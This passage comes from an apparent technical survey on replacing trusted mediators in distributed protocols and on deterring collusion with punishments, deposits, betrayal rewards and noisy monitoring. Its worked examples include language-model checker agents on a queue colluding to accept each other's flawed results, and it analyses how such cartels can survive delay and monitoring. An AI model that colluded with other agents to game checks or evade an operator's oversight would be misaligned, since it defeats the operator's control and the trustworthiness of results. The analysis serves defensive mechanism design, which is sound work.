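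The proof shows only that suitable beliefs exist, which is all the definition requires, so real agents may not hold them. For example, a language-model worker that finds contradictory messages in its log might reasonably conclude that the whole calculation has failed, and the protocol then gives it no reason to keep cooperating.

### An auction without an auctioneer

The 13 purchasing agents could use these methods to auction a delivery slot. With a trusted auctioneer, each firm would submit a sealed bid, and the highest bidder would pay the second-highest bid. To run a *distributed auctioneer* instead, each agent splits its bid into 13 shares, and the agents jointly compute and reveal only the winner and the price. If at most three agents deviate, the deviators learn nothing beyond their own bids and the result.

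This stops the seller's fake-bid attack on online auctions, because a seller who controls one of the 13 agents would have to guess how high to bid. The list of agents has to be fixed beforehand, or the seller could add enough false identities to exceed the limit of three.

Bidders can still collude with one another. Suppose the slot is worth 10 to one firm and 9 to another, and the highest outside bid is 2. If everyone bids honestly, the first firm pays 9 and gains 1, and the second gains nothing. If the two firms toss a coin to decide which of them bids, the winner pays 2, so the first firm gains 4 on average and the second gains 3.5. This also works when the auctioneer is honest, so honest bidding is not a 2-resilient equilibrium even then, and replacing the auctioneer can't make it one.

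Honest bidding also isn't 1-immune, because one malicious agent can take the slot from an honest winner by bidding an absurd amount. If three agents may never bid, an asynchronous auctioneer must be able to decide after ten bids, and the firm with the highest bid may be among the three it leaves out. A firm's expected payoff then depends on the scheduler, which a robust equilibrium doesn't allow.

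The robustness theorem therefore doesn't apply to this auction, but bisimulation still does, because it doesn't require honest bidding to be an equilibrium. Up to three deviators can do only what they could have done to a trusted auctioneer, given the same control over timing. Collecting the bids in one synchronous round would solve the timing problem and reduce the agents needed from 13 to 10, if all honest bids arrive before the round closes.

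Drawing one of the 13 firms at random and offering it the slot at a fixed price does meet the theorem's conditions. No firm can affect another's chances, so no coalition gains unless its members can resell the slot or pay one another. But the slot will often go to a firm with little use for it.

### Why twelve agents are not enough

In 2021, Geffner and Halpern proved that *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* is the best possible general condition for exact replacement in an asynchronous system. The core of the proof concerns four agents, one of whom may deviate. They want to compute a majority vote in secret, with ties counting as 1. A protocol that is certain to finish can't wait for a silent agent, so the scheduler can delay agent 4, who is honest, until the other three have announced a result.

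Suppose that such a protocol exists, and consider three runs in which every agent is honest but the scheduler delays agent 4.

| Run | Agent 1's vote | Agent 2's vote | Agent 3's vote | Agent 4's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result must be 1 in every run, because any three of the votes include at least two 1s.

In run A, agent 1 is allowed to know its own vote and the result, but not whether the 0 came from agent 2 or agent 3. So there must be a run B in which agent 1 sees exactly the same messages. Similarly, agent 2 must not be able to tell in run B whether the 0 came from agent 3 or agent 1, so there must be a run C in which agent 2 sees exactly what it saw in run B.

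Agent 1 sees no difference between runs A and B, so it and agent 2 exchange the same messages in both. Agent 2 sees no difference between runs B and C, so the two agents also exchange the same messages in those runs. Their messages to each other are therefore the same in runs A and C.

Now suppose all four agents vote 0 and agent 3 is malicious. Agent 3 sends agent 1 the messages it would have sent in run C, where agent 1 also voted 0, and sends agent 2 the messages it would have sent in run A, where agent 2 also voted 0. If agents 1 and 2 make the same random choices as in those runs, agent 1 sees exactly what it saw in run C and agent 2 sees exactly what it saw in run A, so both announce 1. The correct result is 0, because at least two of the three counted votes are honest 0s. The supposed protocol therefore fails with nonzero probability.

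Geffner and Halpern's argument replaces a flawed one in Ran Canetti's 1996 thesis. In Canetti's argument, the malicious agent was supposed to make agents 1 and 2 announce different results, but the honest agents could prevent that by running a consensus protocol at the end. Consensus doesn't help against the new attack, because agents 1 and 2 already agree on the wrong result.

The attack extends to larger systems by replacing each agent with a group. With *k* = 2 and *t* = 1, the 12 agents form four groups of three. The scheduler delays one group, the members of another deviate together, and the remaining six agents announce the wrong result. The argument no longer works with 13 agents, because at least one group would need a fourth member.

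### From the vote to a game

The failure of secret voting doesn't by itself show that agents can't replace a mediator in a game. Suppose the agents earn 1 for announcing a valid result, and deviators gain by disrupting it. The agents could compute the result correctly and then publish all their votes. Nobody would gain from knowing the votes, so the protocol could still be an equilibrium even though it doesn't keep them secret.

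Geffner and Halpern therefore design a game that makes leaked information valuable. Each agent's move includes the result and, if it wishes, a guess at everyone's votes. Let *p* be the probability that a coalition guesses correctly using only its own inputs and the result. A correct guess pays 1/*p* − 1, and a wrong guess costs 1. The expected gain is

*p*(1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *p*) = 0.

If *p* is 1/8, a correct guess earns 7 and a wrong guess loses 1. A coalition that has learned nothing extra breaks even on average. If a leak raises its chance of guessing correctly to 1/4, it gains 7/4 − 3/4 = 1 on average.

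The game must also identify who is guessing, because an honest-looking agent might secretly tell its partners its vote. A guess counts only if exactly *k* + *t* agents submit the same one. If *k* = 0, the payoffs change so that a successful guess hurts the other agents instead of benefiting the coalition, which makes the leak a failure of immunity. Other payoffs reward deviators or hurt the honest agents when the honest agents fail to agree on a valid result.

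With a mediator, agents can play this game robustly because the mediator computes the result correctly and reveals nothing else. An equally robust cheap-talk protocol would have to compute the majority correctly and in secret despite *k* + *t* deviators. The four-group attack shows that this is impossible for *n* between 3(*k* + *t*) and 4(*k* + *t*). For smaller systems, down to *k* + *t* + 2 agents, Geffner and Halpern use a different game and Leslie Lamport's 1983 result on the impossibility of consensus.

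### Where fewer agents may be enough

The theorem shows that for each *n* in this range, there is some robust equilibrium that the agents can't implement without the mediator. A particular game may not need more than 4*k* + 4*t* agents. For example, the two agents who multiply their private bits need no mediator, although the general condition for *k* = 1 would require five agents. *Communication games* notes that sending each other the bits is an equilibrium even with asynchronous messages.

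The argument also depends on secrecy, because both steps that link the three runs require that an agent not learn who cast the 0. If votes can be public, the agents can broadcast them, use consensus to agree on which ones to count, and take the majority. Asynchronous consensus is possible whenever fewer than a third of the agents deviate, so ten agents could do this despite three deviators. But on the queue, an accomplice could again read the other votes before casting its own.

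The lower bound doesn't rule out protocols that occasionally fail. The attack on the majority vote works only if the honest agents make particular random choices, which may be very unlikely, so it doesn't contradict the version that needs ten agents and accepts a small error. The results assume that deviators have unlimited computing power, and Abraham and colleagues leave open how far cryptography would change the numbers in an asynchronous system.

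Finally, the attack applies only to protocols that are certain to finish. Geffner and Halpern (2019) show that with *n* > 3*f*, deviators can disrupt their protocol only by stopping honest agents from finishing. Any honest agent that does finish gets a correct result. Three deviators among 12 agents could therefore stall this protocol but couldn't falsify its result, so a credible punishment for stalling can reduce the number of honest agents required.

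## Punishing colluders and paying them to defect

Replacing a mediator exactly in an asynchronous system takes 13 agents if two are rational colluders and one is malicious, because the protocol has to finish even if all three go silent. But if stalling leaves the colluders worse off than finishing, they have no reason to go silent. The designer then has to plan for only the malicious agent going silent, and 11 agents are enough.

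A *punishment strategy* is a set of moves that honest agents fall back on to make stalling costly. Let σ be the intended profile and ρ a profile of moves in the underlying game. As Abraham and colleagues define it, ρ is an *m-punishment strategy* with respect to σ if, for every coalition K of at most *m* agents, every joint choice of moves τ and every scheduler *e*,

uᵢ(ρ; K→τ) < uᵢ(σ; *e*) for every *i* in K.

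This has to hold whatever private information the members of K have. Every colluder must do worse under the punishment than if everyone had stayed honest, however the colluders respond to it.

On the queue with seven workers, the others could punish colluders by voting against every result. An author in a coalition of four has only three accomplices among its six checkers, one vote short of a majority, so no colluder earns credit. If every worker expects some credit from honest checking, this is a 4-punishment strategy. It doesn't deter a coalition of five, or a worker who already knows that honest checkers will reject its result and so has nothing to lose.

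Some equilibria have no punishment strategy. When workers A and B report each other, each gets −3, and neither can reduce the other's payoff further. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 and either can punish the other by reporting, so in this game the colluders have a threat available but the operator doesn't.

### How a threat replaces honest agents

Suppose eight agents in a synchronous system each hold a share of a secret number, and two rational agents and one malicious agent may lie about theirs. To hide the number from three agents, the shares must lie on a curve of degree 3, and two such curves have at most three points in common. The agents accept a curve if at least seven of the eight reported shares fit it. The malicious agent alone can't stop them from accepting the correct curve, because the other seven shares are genuine. The three deviators together can't get a wrong curve accepted,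 because it would fit at most three honest shares and their own three. If the rational agents lie, they can at most prevent any curve from fitting seven shares, and then the honest agents punish them.

With seven agents, the rule would have to accept six matching shares, and a wrong curve could pass. In general, *n* − *t* must exceed 2(*k* + *t*), so *n* > 2*k* + 3*t*.

A similar argument works without synchrony. The agents can now wait for *n* − *t* confirmations that shares have arrived, because only malicious agents will withhold theirs. Up to *k* + *t* of these may come from deviators, so at least *n* − *k* − 2*t* honest agents have shares. Recovering the number requires 2(*k* + *t*) + 1 genuine shares, so *n* must exceed 3*k* + 4*t*. If the agents attach a check to each share and accept a small error, *k* + *t* + 1 genuine shares are enough, so the condition is again *n* > 2*k* + 3*t*.

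| Setting | Without punishment | With punishment | Agents for k = 2, t = 1 | Largest group the punishment must hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous | n > 3k + 3t | n > 2k + 3t | 10 falls to 8 | k + t = 3 |
| Asynchronous, exact | n > 4k + 4t | n > 3k + 4t | 13 falls to 11 | k + t = 3 |
| Asynchronous, small error | n > 3k + 3t | n > 2k + 3t | 10 falls to 8 | 2k + 2t = 6 |

The saving is always *k*, because a threat has no effect on malicious agents. An operator who can't tell whether a worker is rational should count it as malicious here.

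The synchronous bounds can't be improved in general. In their paper on lower bounds, Abraham and colleagues show that when *n* ≤ 3*k* + 3*t*, some equilibria need both a punishment strategy and known payoffs. When *n* ≤ 2*k* + 3*t*, even having both isn't always enough, and accepting a small error doesn't help.

It is unknown whether the asynchronous condition *n* > 3*k* + 4*t* is the best possible. Geffner and Halpern left the question open in 2021 and again in the journal version, *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023), and no answer appears to have been published since. In the example, eleven agents are enough, but nobody seems to have shown that ten are too few.

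Abraham and colleagues prove that the smaller synchronous protocol also can't have a fixed maximum number of rounds, because with such a limit the punishment must stop working at some point. Roughly, an agent that knows which message is last can withhold it once it has learned what it wants. The protocol therefore has to use randomness to keep its length uncertain, although the expected length is finite. Elchanan Ben-Porath's 2003 protocol, an early use of punishment in this setting, has a fixed limit and so can't work in general.

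### All honest agents must finish, or none

In the asynchronous protocols, the honest agents put the punishment in their wills, so it takes effect if the talk never ends.

This creates a problem if some honest agents finish and others don't. With 11 agents and three deviators, a 3-punishment strategy relies on all eight honest agents. If five of them have already finished and made their normal moves, only three are left to punish, which may be too few.

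The protocol must therefore *coterminate*, meaning that either all honest agents finish or none do. Abraham and colleagues add a final step to ensure this. Once an agent has its result, it broadcasts "OK" and waits for OKs from 3(*k* + *t*) + 1 agents, or ten in this case, before it moves. At least seven of the ten must be honest, and the rest of the protocol guarantees that once seven honest agents have their results, the eighth will get its result too. The broadcast method ensures that an OK that reaches one honest agent eventually reaches them all, so if one honest agent counts ten, the others will too.

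That kind of broadcast requires *n* > 3(*k* + *t*), which the eight-agent version doesn't meet. That version guarantees only that either all five honest agents finish or at most three do. In the worst case, three honest agents carry on as normal and only two are left to punish the three deviators. The punishment therefore has to work when two agents carry it out and six don't, which explains the 2*k* + 2*t* in the table.

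An operator could build such a punishment into a queue of eight workers by shipping each result unless at least two workers object. Two honest workers can then block everything the colluders produce, but a single malicious worker can't block anything. The condition *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* always leaves at least *t* + 1 punishers, so an operator can let any group of *t* + 1 agents punish without giving the *t* malicious agents that power.

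### When the threat fails

Unlike the 13-agent protocol, a protocol with punishment requires the designer to know what the agents dislike. Rejecting results hurts a worker that wants credit, but may not hurt one that only wants to clear its tasks quickly.

Even if the designer has the payoffs right, colluders may come to prefer the punishment partway through. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, the mediator tosses two coins, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. If everyone obeys, they all get 1 when *b* is 0 and 2 when *b* is 1, or 1.5 on average. The punishment gives everyone 1.1. Before announcing *b*, the mediator sends each agent *i* the remainder of *a* + *bi* after division by 2. An agent can't work out *b* from its own message, but agents 3 and 4 can by comparing theirs, which differ exactly when *b* is 1. If *b* is 0, they would rather stall and get 1.1 than finish and get 1. Stalling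 works only when the agents are replacing the mediator, since a real one would carry on without them.

Abraham and colleagues solve this by having the agents imitate a mediator that reveals essentially nothing except each agent's final move, so colluders learn nothing along the way that could make the punishment attractive.

Because nobody can tell who caused a stall, the punishment also falls on honest agents. In the 11-agent protocol, each agent waits for ten confirmations. If two agents accidentally crash, the other nine wait forever and their wills trigger the punishment for everyone. The 13-agent protocol would still finish after two crashes. An operator who uses punishment to run the protocol with two fewer agents therefore needs a much more reliable estimate of how many may crash.

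Honest agents may also be reluctant to carry out a punishment that leaves them worse off. Ben-Porath requires the punishment itself to be an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by refusing to take part. Abraham and colleagues drop this requirement. Dropping it is reasonable for agents that run fixed code, but less so for a language model that decides what to do at each step.

### Deposits and the time it takes to prove fraud

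A *deposit* lets the operator collect the penalty in advance, so an agent can't escape it by vanishing or coming back under a new name.

Suppose a colluder gains *g* and keeps it even if caught, but loses a deposit *d* if proof of the collusion arrives before it withdraws the money. If this happens with probability *p*, collusion pays *g* − *pd* on average. To deter it, *pd* must be at least *g*. (The earlier condition for fines was slightly different because it assumed that a colluder who is caught also loses the gain.)

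Delay reduces *p*. Suppose workers can withdraw their deposits 24 hours after a task, and the time until proof arrives follows an exponential distribution, so that *p* = 1 − e^(−24/*D*) for an average delay of *D* hours. With *g* = 2, the minimum deposit is:

| Average delay of proof | Probability that it arrives in time | Deposit needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 98% | 2.0 |
| 24 hours | 63% | 3.2 |
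| 48 hours | 39% | 5.1 |
| 10 days | 10% | 21.0 |

These figures hold only if colluders can't influence the delay. If they can slow down whoever holds the evidence, *p* is lower. Under the ex post standard, the deposit has to deter collusion for every scheduler, including one that holds the proof back until the 24 hours are over. Then *p* is 0 and no deposit is large enough. A longer withdrawal period doesn't help, because the scheduler can always delay the proof for longer.

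Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) prove a related result for blockchains in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*. They ask when a protocol can make it expensive to get honest participants to accept conflicting records, without also reducing the value of what honest participants own. If message delays have a known bound and honest depositors stay online, a protocol can do this against any attacker with less than two-thirds of the deposits. If the bound is unknown, no protocol can do it against an attacker with one-third or more, because the attacker can cash out before the proof of its guilt arrives. Attackers with less than one-third can't produce conflicting records in a well-designed protocol anyway, so without a known bound, confiscating deposits fails in the cases where it would be needed.

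An operator that holds the deposits itself can get around this by releasing a worker's deposit once someone has audited the worker's votes, instead of after a fixed time. But the audit may depend on logs from other workers. If one of them never sends its log, the operator must either keep an honest worker's deposit forever or release it without a full audit.

### Paying a colluder to betray the others

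*TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) combines deposits with a reward for betraying fellow colluders. The protocol is for agents that must agree on one record in a partially synchronous system, where some of them could profit from a disagreement. Suppose seven agents keep a shared record of who has booked a delivery slot. Colluders could convince some honest agents that the slot belongs to one buyer and the rest that it belongs to another, then collect payment from both buyers. According to the paper, attackers in 2020 used conflicting records of digital money to spend $70,000 twice on Bitcoin Gold and $5.6 million twice on Ethereum Classic.

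Let t₀ be the largest whole number below *n*/3, which is 2 for seven agents. A protocol that tolerates t₀ silent agents must let an agent decide after hearing from *n* − t₀ agents, or five here, including itself. If slow messages split the four honest agents into two pairs, three colluders can bring each pair up to five and lead the two pairs to different decisions.

To do this, the colluders have to sign contradictory messages, and anyone who sees both versions has a *proof of fraud*. In an *accountable* protocol, every disagreement eventually gives the honest agents such proofs against at least t₀ + 1 agents. But the proofs may arrive after the colluders have collected their money. TRAP therefore adds a stage before the decision becomes final:

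1. Every agent pays a deposit *L* before the protocol starts.
2. The agents run an accountable consensus protocol, but treat the result as provisional.
3. Each agent broadcasts an encrypted message. It normally contains a fingerprint of the provisional result, but a colluder who has decided to betray the others puts in the proofs of fraud.
4. Each agent broadcasts a list of the first *n* − t₀ encrypted messages it received.
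5. The agents publish the keys to their messages. If *n* − t₀ messages contain the same result, that result is final.
6. If some messages contain valid proofs, the agents exclude the proven cheats from the rest of the process. They pick one eligible betrayer at random and pay it a reward *R*. All the other proven cheats lose their deposits, including betrayers who weren't picked. The agents then choose one of the two provisional results, or merge them.

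In the example, one betrayer is enough. When it sends proofs in place of a result, each pair of honest agents has only four matching messages and can't finish. In general, the number of betrayers *m* must exceed (*k* + *t* − *n*)/2 + t₀. The smaller group of honest agents has at most (*n* − *k* − *t*)/2 members, and that many betrayers leave it short of the *n* − t₀ messages it needs. If 32 rational and 17 malicious agents collude in a group of 100, it takes eight betrayers.

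Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that the bait works if *n* > 3*k*/2 + 3*t* and *n* > 2(*k* + *t*). Tolerating two rational colluders and one malicious one then requires seven agents, compared with ten for ordinary consensus. The paper's example of seven agents, with one rational and two malicious, doesn't meet the first condition, which would require eight agents. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 8 and 11 above, because TRAP solves only the agreement problem and relies on unforgeable signatures.

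### How large the reward has to be

Suppose a successful attack earns *G* in total and the malicious agents let the rational ones have all of it, so each gets *G*/*k*. A betrayer who expects *m* − 1 others to betray as well wins *R* with probability 1/*m* and otherwise loses *L*. Betrayal is the better choice if

*R*/*m* − (*m* − 1)*L*/*m* > *G*/*k*.

The reward has to come out of the confiscated deposits, or honest agents would pay for it. At least t₀ + 1 agents are exposed and one of them wins, so the others lose at least t₀*L*. Setting *R* = t₀*L* and solving for *L* gives

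*L* > *mG* / (*k*(t₀ − *m* + 1)).

In the example with seven agents, suppose *G* is 8, so the two rational colluders expect 4 each. The deposit *L* must then be more than 2. If *L* is 3, the reward is 6, and either colluder prefers betrayal. The reward comes from the two losers, who forfeit 3 each, so three rational agents would gain nothing by staging a fake attack and sharing the reward.

If the operator doesn't know how many of the colluders are rational, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recommend a deposit slightly above *G*/t₀, since one rational colluder might get the whole gain. The *n* deposits then total at least three times *G*, which is a lot of money to tie up if *G* is the value of every booking in the system. If the operator underestimates *G*, the bait may be too small.

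### What the bait can and can't break

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that when *n* ≤ 3(*k* + *t*) and rational agents profit from disagreement, no protocol can guarantee agreement without a bait, meaning a reason for at least *m* colluders to abandon the attack. Otherwise the colluders can always wait for slow messages to divide the honest agents. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) shows that a bait is also necessary when the faulty agents merely crash and *k* + 2*t* ≥ *n*. For example, a protocol that lets seven workers survive three crashes needs a bait to resist even one worker that profits from disagreement.

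TRAP's guarantee is weaker than the ε-(k,t)-robustness the paper claims. If both rational colluders in the example stick to the attack, each gets 4. The bait only tempts each of them to defect, so the guarantee is closer to coalition-proofness and doesn't cover colluders who can bind themselves to the attack.

The temptation to betray is also much weaker when *m* is greater than 1. The proof shows that a colluder prefers betrayal if it expects *m* − 1 others to betray too. In the group of 100, a colluder can't stop the attack by betraying alone, and TRAP pays no reward once an attack has succeeded. So if each colluder expects the others to go along with the attack, going along can also be an equilibrium, and breaking it requires eight colluders to coordinate their betrayal.

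TRAP also works against only one kind of misconduct, because a proof of fraud consists of two contradictory signed messages. A checker on the queue who knowingly accepts a flawed result signs only one message, which looks the same as an honest mistake. To use a bait against such votes, the operator would need other evidence, such as a test that the result fails or a log of the deal.

### Contracts for and against collusion

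Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli note that their bait closely resembles one in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), by Dong, Wang and colleagues. That scheme is for a client who pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and compares their answers, a check that fails if the providers agree to return the same made-up answer. To set the providers against each other, it uses *smart contracts*, programs that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. It assumes a trusted third party to host the contracts.

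Suppose each provider gets 5 for an answer that matches the other's, and computing it honestly costs 3. Each then earns 2 by working honestly, or 5 if they agree to make up the same answer. The client's first contract requires a deposit of 10 from each. If the answers differ, an arbiter repeats the computation and gives the cheater's deposit to the honest provider. A provider who secretly computes the right answer while its partner cheats earns 5 − 3 + 10 = 12, which is more than the 5 from colluding, so the pact fails.

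But the providers can write their own contract, under which each also deposits 10 and forfeits it to its partner if it submits anything but the agreed answer. Betrayal then earns only 2, so keeping the pact is again more profitable.

The client responds with another contract, which rewards a provider for reporting the pact. The traitor submits the agreed false answer publicly and gives the client the correct one separately. Since it has done what the pact requires, it keeps its deposit with the colluders. If the client pays the traitor as much as an honest provider would have earned, the traitor gets 12.

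Colluders could respond with a contract that penalizes them based on who receives a reward or escapes a fine, rather than on their answers. TRAP seems vulnerable to this because everyone can see who wins the reward. In the example with seven agents, betrayal pays 6 and the attack pays 4, so the colluders could deter betrayal by each locking up slightly more than 2, which a colluder would forfeit if it won the reward. The operator could raise the reward, but only by raising every agent's deposit, while the colluders would only have to match the increase among themselves.

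The operator therefore has reason to keep betrayals secret, for example by fining the traitor in public and repaying it later through its owner. It can also try to keep agents away from anything that could enforce their promises, such as payment accounts or blockchain wallets. This may be possible when the operator controls the workers' tools, but it is much harder when agents from different firms trade with one another, because they need some way to pay.

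### Rewards for the first to report

Competition authorities usually offer full immunity only to the first cartel member to confess, so that each member worries that another will confess first. In an asynchronous system, the scheduler determines whose report arrives first.

With the same numbers as before, the first colluder to report gains 6, any colluder who isn't first loses 3, and each rational colluder gains 4 if the attack succeeds. If a colluder expects to be first with probability *q*, reporting is worthwhile only if 6*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 4, or *q* > 7/9. A malicious partner with a faster connection can push *q* well below this by threatening to file its own report as soon as it sees another one. The race to report, which was meant to make colluders distrust one another, then discourages them from reporting at all.

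Hiding the reports doesn't fully solve this. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli point out that malicious agents could always submit a hidden report and reveal it only if someone else betrays them. In TRAP, this would make their attack fail, because each encrypted message contains either the provisional result or the proofs, and an agent that sends proofs doesn't help finalise the result.

The lists in step 4 prevent late claims. A betrayer is eligible for the reward only if their encrypted message appears on at least t₀ + 1 lists. Betrayers wait to publish their keys until enough lists are circulating that nobody else can qualify. The draw among those who qualify is random, so it doesn't matter whose message arrived first.

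### Leniency for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues map human anti-collusion mechanisms to AI and sort them into five kinds: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They also name four obstacles. Agents are easy to rename, collusion is hard to tell from useful cooperation, coordination may be hard to attribute to particular agents, and agents may learn to evade detection.

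Attribution is a particular problem for leniency policies, which depend on a colluder being able to recognize and prove what it has done. Two checkers that have drifted into lenient voting by reacting to each other's past votes have no agreement to disclose as evidence, and it is unclear which of them should get immunity.

Agents could also adapt by reporting collusion that never happened. Suppose a worker earns 6 for a report that the operator believes and loses 3 for one it rejects. False reports are then profitable whenever the operator believes more than a third of them. TRAP avoids this because nobody can forge another agent's signature. A chat log is weaker evidence, since a worker can invite a colleague to collude just to report them. Paying only the reporter's share of a proven loss would reduce the incentive to do this, but it might also leave too little to tempt real colluders to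 report.

A deposit or reward belongs to the firm that runs the agent, so it changes the agent's behaviour only if the firm retrains or replaces the agent, or if the model acts on the payoffs described in its prompt. When the agents have separate owners, leniency can still influence the firms, which may search their own logs for evidence to exchange for a reward. When one operator owns all the agents, a reward only moves money between its own accounts, so the scheme depends entirely on how the models respond to the promise of a reward.

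## How delay and noise affect a cartel in repeated play

Colluders may betray one another even when the operator offers no reward for it. A worker can take its partner's accepting vote and then refuse to give one in return. Partners who expect to deal with each other again can deter this by threatening to end the arrangement. But the threat is weak if they learn of a betrayal late, or can't tell whether it happened. The delay and uncertainty that make honest protocols hard to build therefore cause problems for a cartel too. Aumann's theorem on endlessly repeated games leaves these problems out, because his players see every past move and care only about their long-run average payoff.

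### How patient colluders have to be

Two workers, A and B, vote on each other's results in every round. They earn credit for results that pass and for flaws they find. If both accept results without reading them, each gets C per round. If both check honestly, each gets N. A worker that checks honestly while its partner still accepts unread gets D, because its own result passes and it earns credit for the flaws it finds in its partner's. With D > C > N, both workers earn more under a pact to accept unread than if both check honestly, but either can earn more in a given round by breaking the pact in that round.

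A payoff one round from now counts *r* times as much as the same payoff today, where the *discount factor* *r* is between 0 and 1. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the two agents will meet again.

Both workers threaten permanent retaliation, so a worker that learns of a betrayal checks honestly from then on. It learns of the betrayal L rounds later than it would if votes became public at the end of each round. A cheater therefore collects D for L + 1 rounds and N in every later round. Colluding forever is worth C/(1 − *r*), while cheating is worth

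[D(1 − *r*^(L+1)) + N*r*^(L+1)] / (1 − *r*).

Colluding is at least as good when

*r*^(L+1) ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In a made-up example with D = 5, C = 3 and N = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. In the last column of the table, *r* is the chance of meeting again.

| Extra rounds before cheating shows (L) | Lowest *r* that sustains collusion | Rounds the pair must expect to have together |
| --- | --- | --- |
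| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | about 8 |
| 9 | 0.93 | about 15 |

A harsher threat wouldn't help the cartel, because a worker can always get at least N by checking honestly. If the condition fails, the pair can't sustain collusion in every round.

Delay doesn't deter very patient colluders, though. At *r* = 0.99, the operator would have to hide the votes for at least 68 extra rounds. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) proves this point more generally by extending the *folk theorem* to fixed, finite delays that may differ between pairs of players. Roughly, under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it to.

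### An unpredictable lag can help the cartel

An operator might hope to do better by making the lag unpredictable. In the same example with *r* = 0.85, a certain lag of 4 breaks the cartel, since 0.85⁵ is about 0.44. Now suppose each vote becomes public after either 0 or 8 extra rounds, with equal chance, and the voter can't tell which. The average lag is still 4, but the relevant quantity is now the average of 0.85 and 0.85⁹, which is about 0.54. The cartel holds. (A worker that keeps cheating may also give itself away through a later vote, which makes cheating even less attractive.)

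This is because early rounds count for more than late ones. Cutting the lag from 4 to 0 raises *r*^(L+1) by 0.41, while increasing it from 4 to 8 lowers it by only 0.21. For a given average lag, varying the lag therefore always helps the colluders, so an operator using delay as a deterrent should delay every vote by the same amount.

This changes if a worker can predict or cause the lag. A worker that knows its vote will stay hidden for eight extra rounds gains by cheating then, because 0.85⁹ is only 0.23, so the pact fails the ex post test. That test is the right one for an operator who wants to prove that honest checking is stable, but failing it doesn't show that a cartel will collapse, because two workers who both expect even odds would keep this pact.

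### Punishing loyal partners

The analysis so far assumes that cheating is always detected eventually. If the votes are secret, A sees only whether its result passed, and a rejection may have come from honest checkers rather than from cheating.

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) analyses the same difficulty for firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and the price also moves with random demand. In the paper's equilibrium, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time and then go back to colluding.

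No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows that a low price only means weak demand. They must still respond with a price war, because otherwise overproducing would be profitable. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price falls below the trigger with probability 0.025 in any collusive week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars. These figures roughly match estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

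Green and Porter showed that repeated price wars can help sustain collusion, whereas economists had tended to read them as a sign that it was failing. An operator that sees two workers exchange favours, fall out and then resume the exchange shouldn't assume that their pact has ended.

A short calculation gives the cost of these false alarms. Let *f* be the probability of an alarm in a round when both workers are loyal, and *q* the higher probability when one cheats. Let X be what each worker loses, in total, from the retaliation that follows an alarm. To deter cheating, (*q* − *f*)X must be at least D − C. Loyal workers lose *f*X per round on average, so the best they can average is

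C − (D − C)/(*q*/*f* − 1).

With the payoffs above, each worker averages 2.33 per round instead of 3 when *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. If an alarm is only twice as likely after cheating as after loyalty, each worker averages 1, the same as from honest checking, so the pact gains them nothing however patient they are.

This helps an operator that keeps votes secret. In the earlier example, an author has one accomplice among six checkers, and each of the other five wrongly accepts a flawed result 20% of the time. The result fails with probability 94.2% if the accomplice is loyal and 99.3% if it isn't, so the author learns almost nothing about the accomplice's loyalty from a rejection. With enough retaliation to deter the accomplice from betrayal, each of them would lose about 18 times what a cheater gains per round. If the operator publishes the individual votes, the author sees any betrayal directly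 and the losses from false alarms disappear.

### When quick reactions break a cartel

Faster information helps colluders when it is accurate, because they can punish cheating sooner. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of more patient players, more frequent moves and faster reports, which are equivalent under perfect monitoring. When monitoring is noisy, patience still helps cooperation, but more frequent moves and faster reports make it harder if the players are already patient.

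Suppose, in the example with *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, that the operator releases results every two rounds. The workers can then choose to retaliate only if both results look bad, which happens 4% of the time by chance and 16% of the time if one of them cheats in one round. The ratio is still four to one, but each test now covers two rounds, so the loss from false alarms falls from 0.67 to 0.33 per round, ignoring discounting between the two rounds. The workers need a harsher threat, worth about 17 instead of 3.3, which only patient workers can make.

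Holding back results can therefore help a cartel if the results are noisy, but hurts it if they are accurate. An operator can still collect votes in batches without releasing the outcomes in batches.

The most extreme result comes from Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). They show that two firms can gain essentially nothing from colluding if three conditions hold:

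- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events
- the firms can react to it very quickly
- the information depends only on their total output, and not on what each one produces

When firms move more often, the gain from cheating before the next move shrinks in proportion to the time between moves, but the probability of a false alarm at each move shrinks only roughly with the square root of that time. A firm that moves 100 times as often therefore faces about ten times as many false alarms per year, and the losses from them eventually cancel all the cartel's gains. In a numerical example with 100 moves a year, collusion raises profits by at most 1.5% over competition, while perfect collusion would raise them by 12.5%.

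The firms can't solve this by agreeing to ignore the data until the end of the year. A firm that sees high prices in the first half has little reason to fear the year-end review, so it overproduces in the second half. Each firm also expects the other to cut back if prices look low, which makes overproducing early even more tempting.

Side payments don't help either, as long as the amount the firms can throw away or pay to outsiders is limited. The firms can't tell from a low price which of them overproduced. If a low price triggers a payment from one firm to the other, the recipient has a reason to push the price down.

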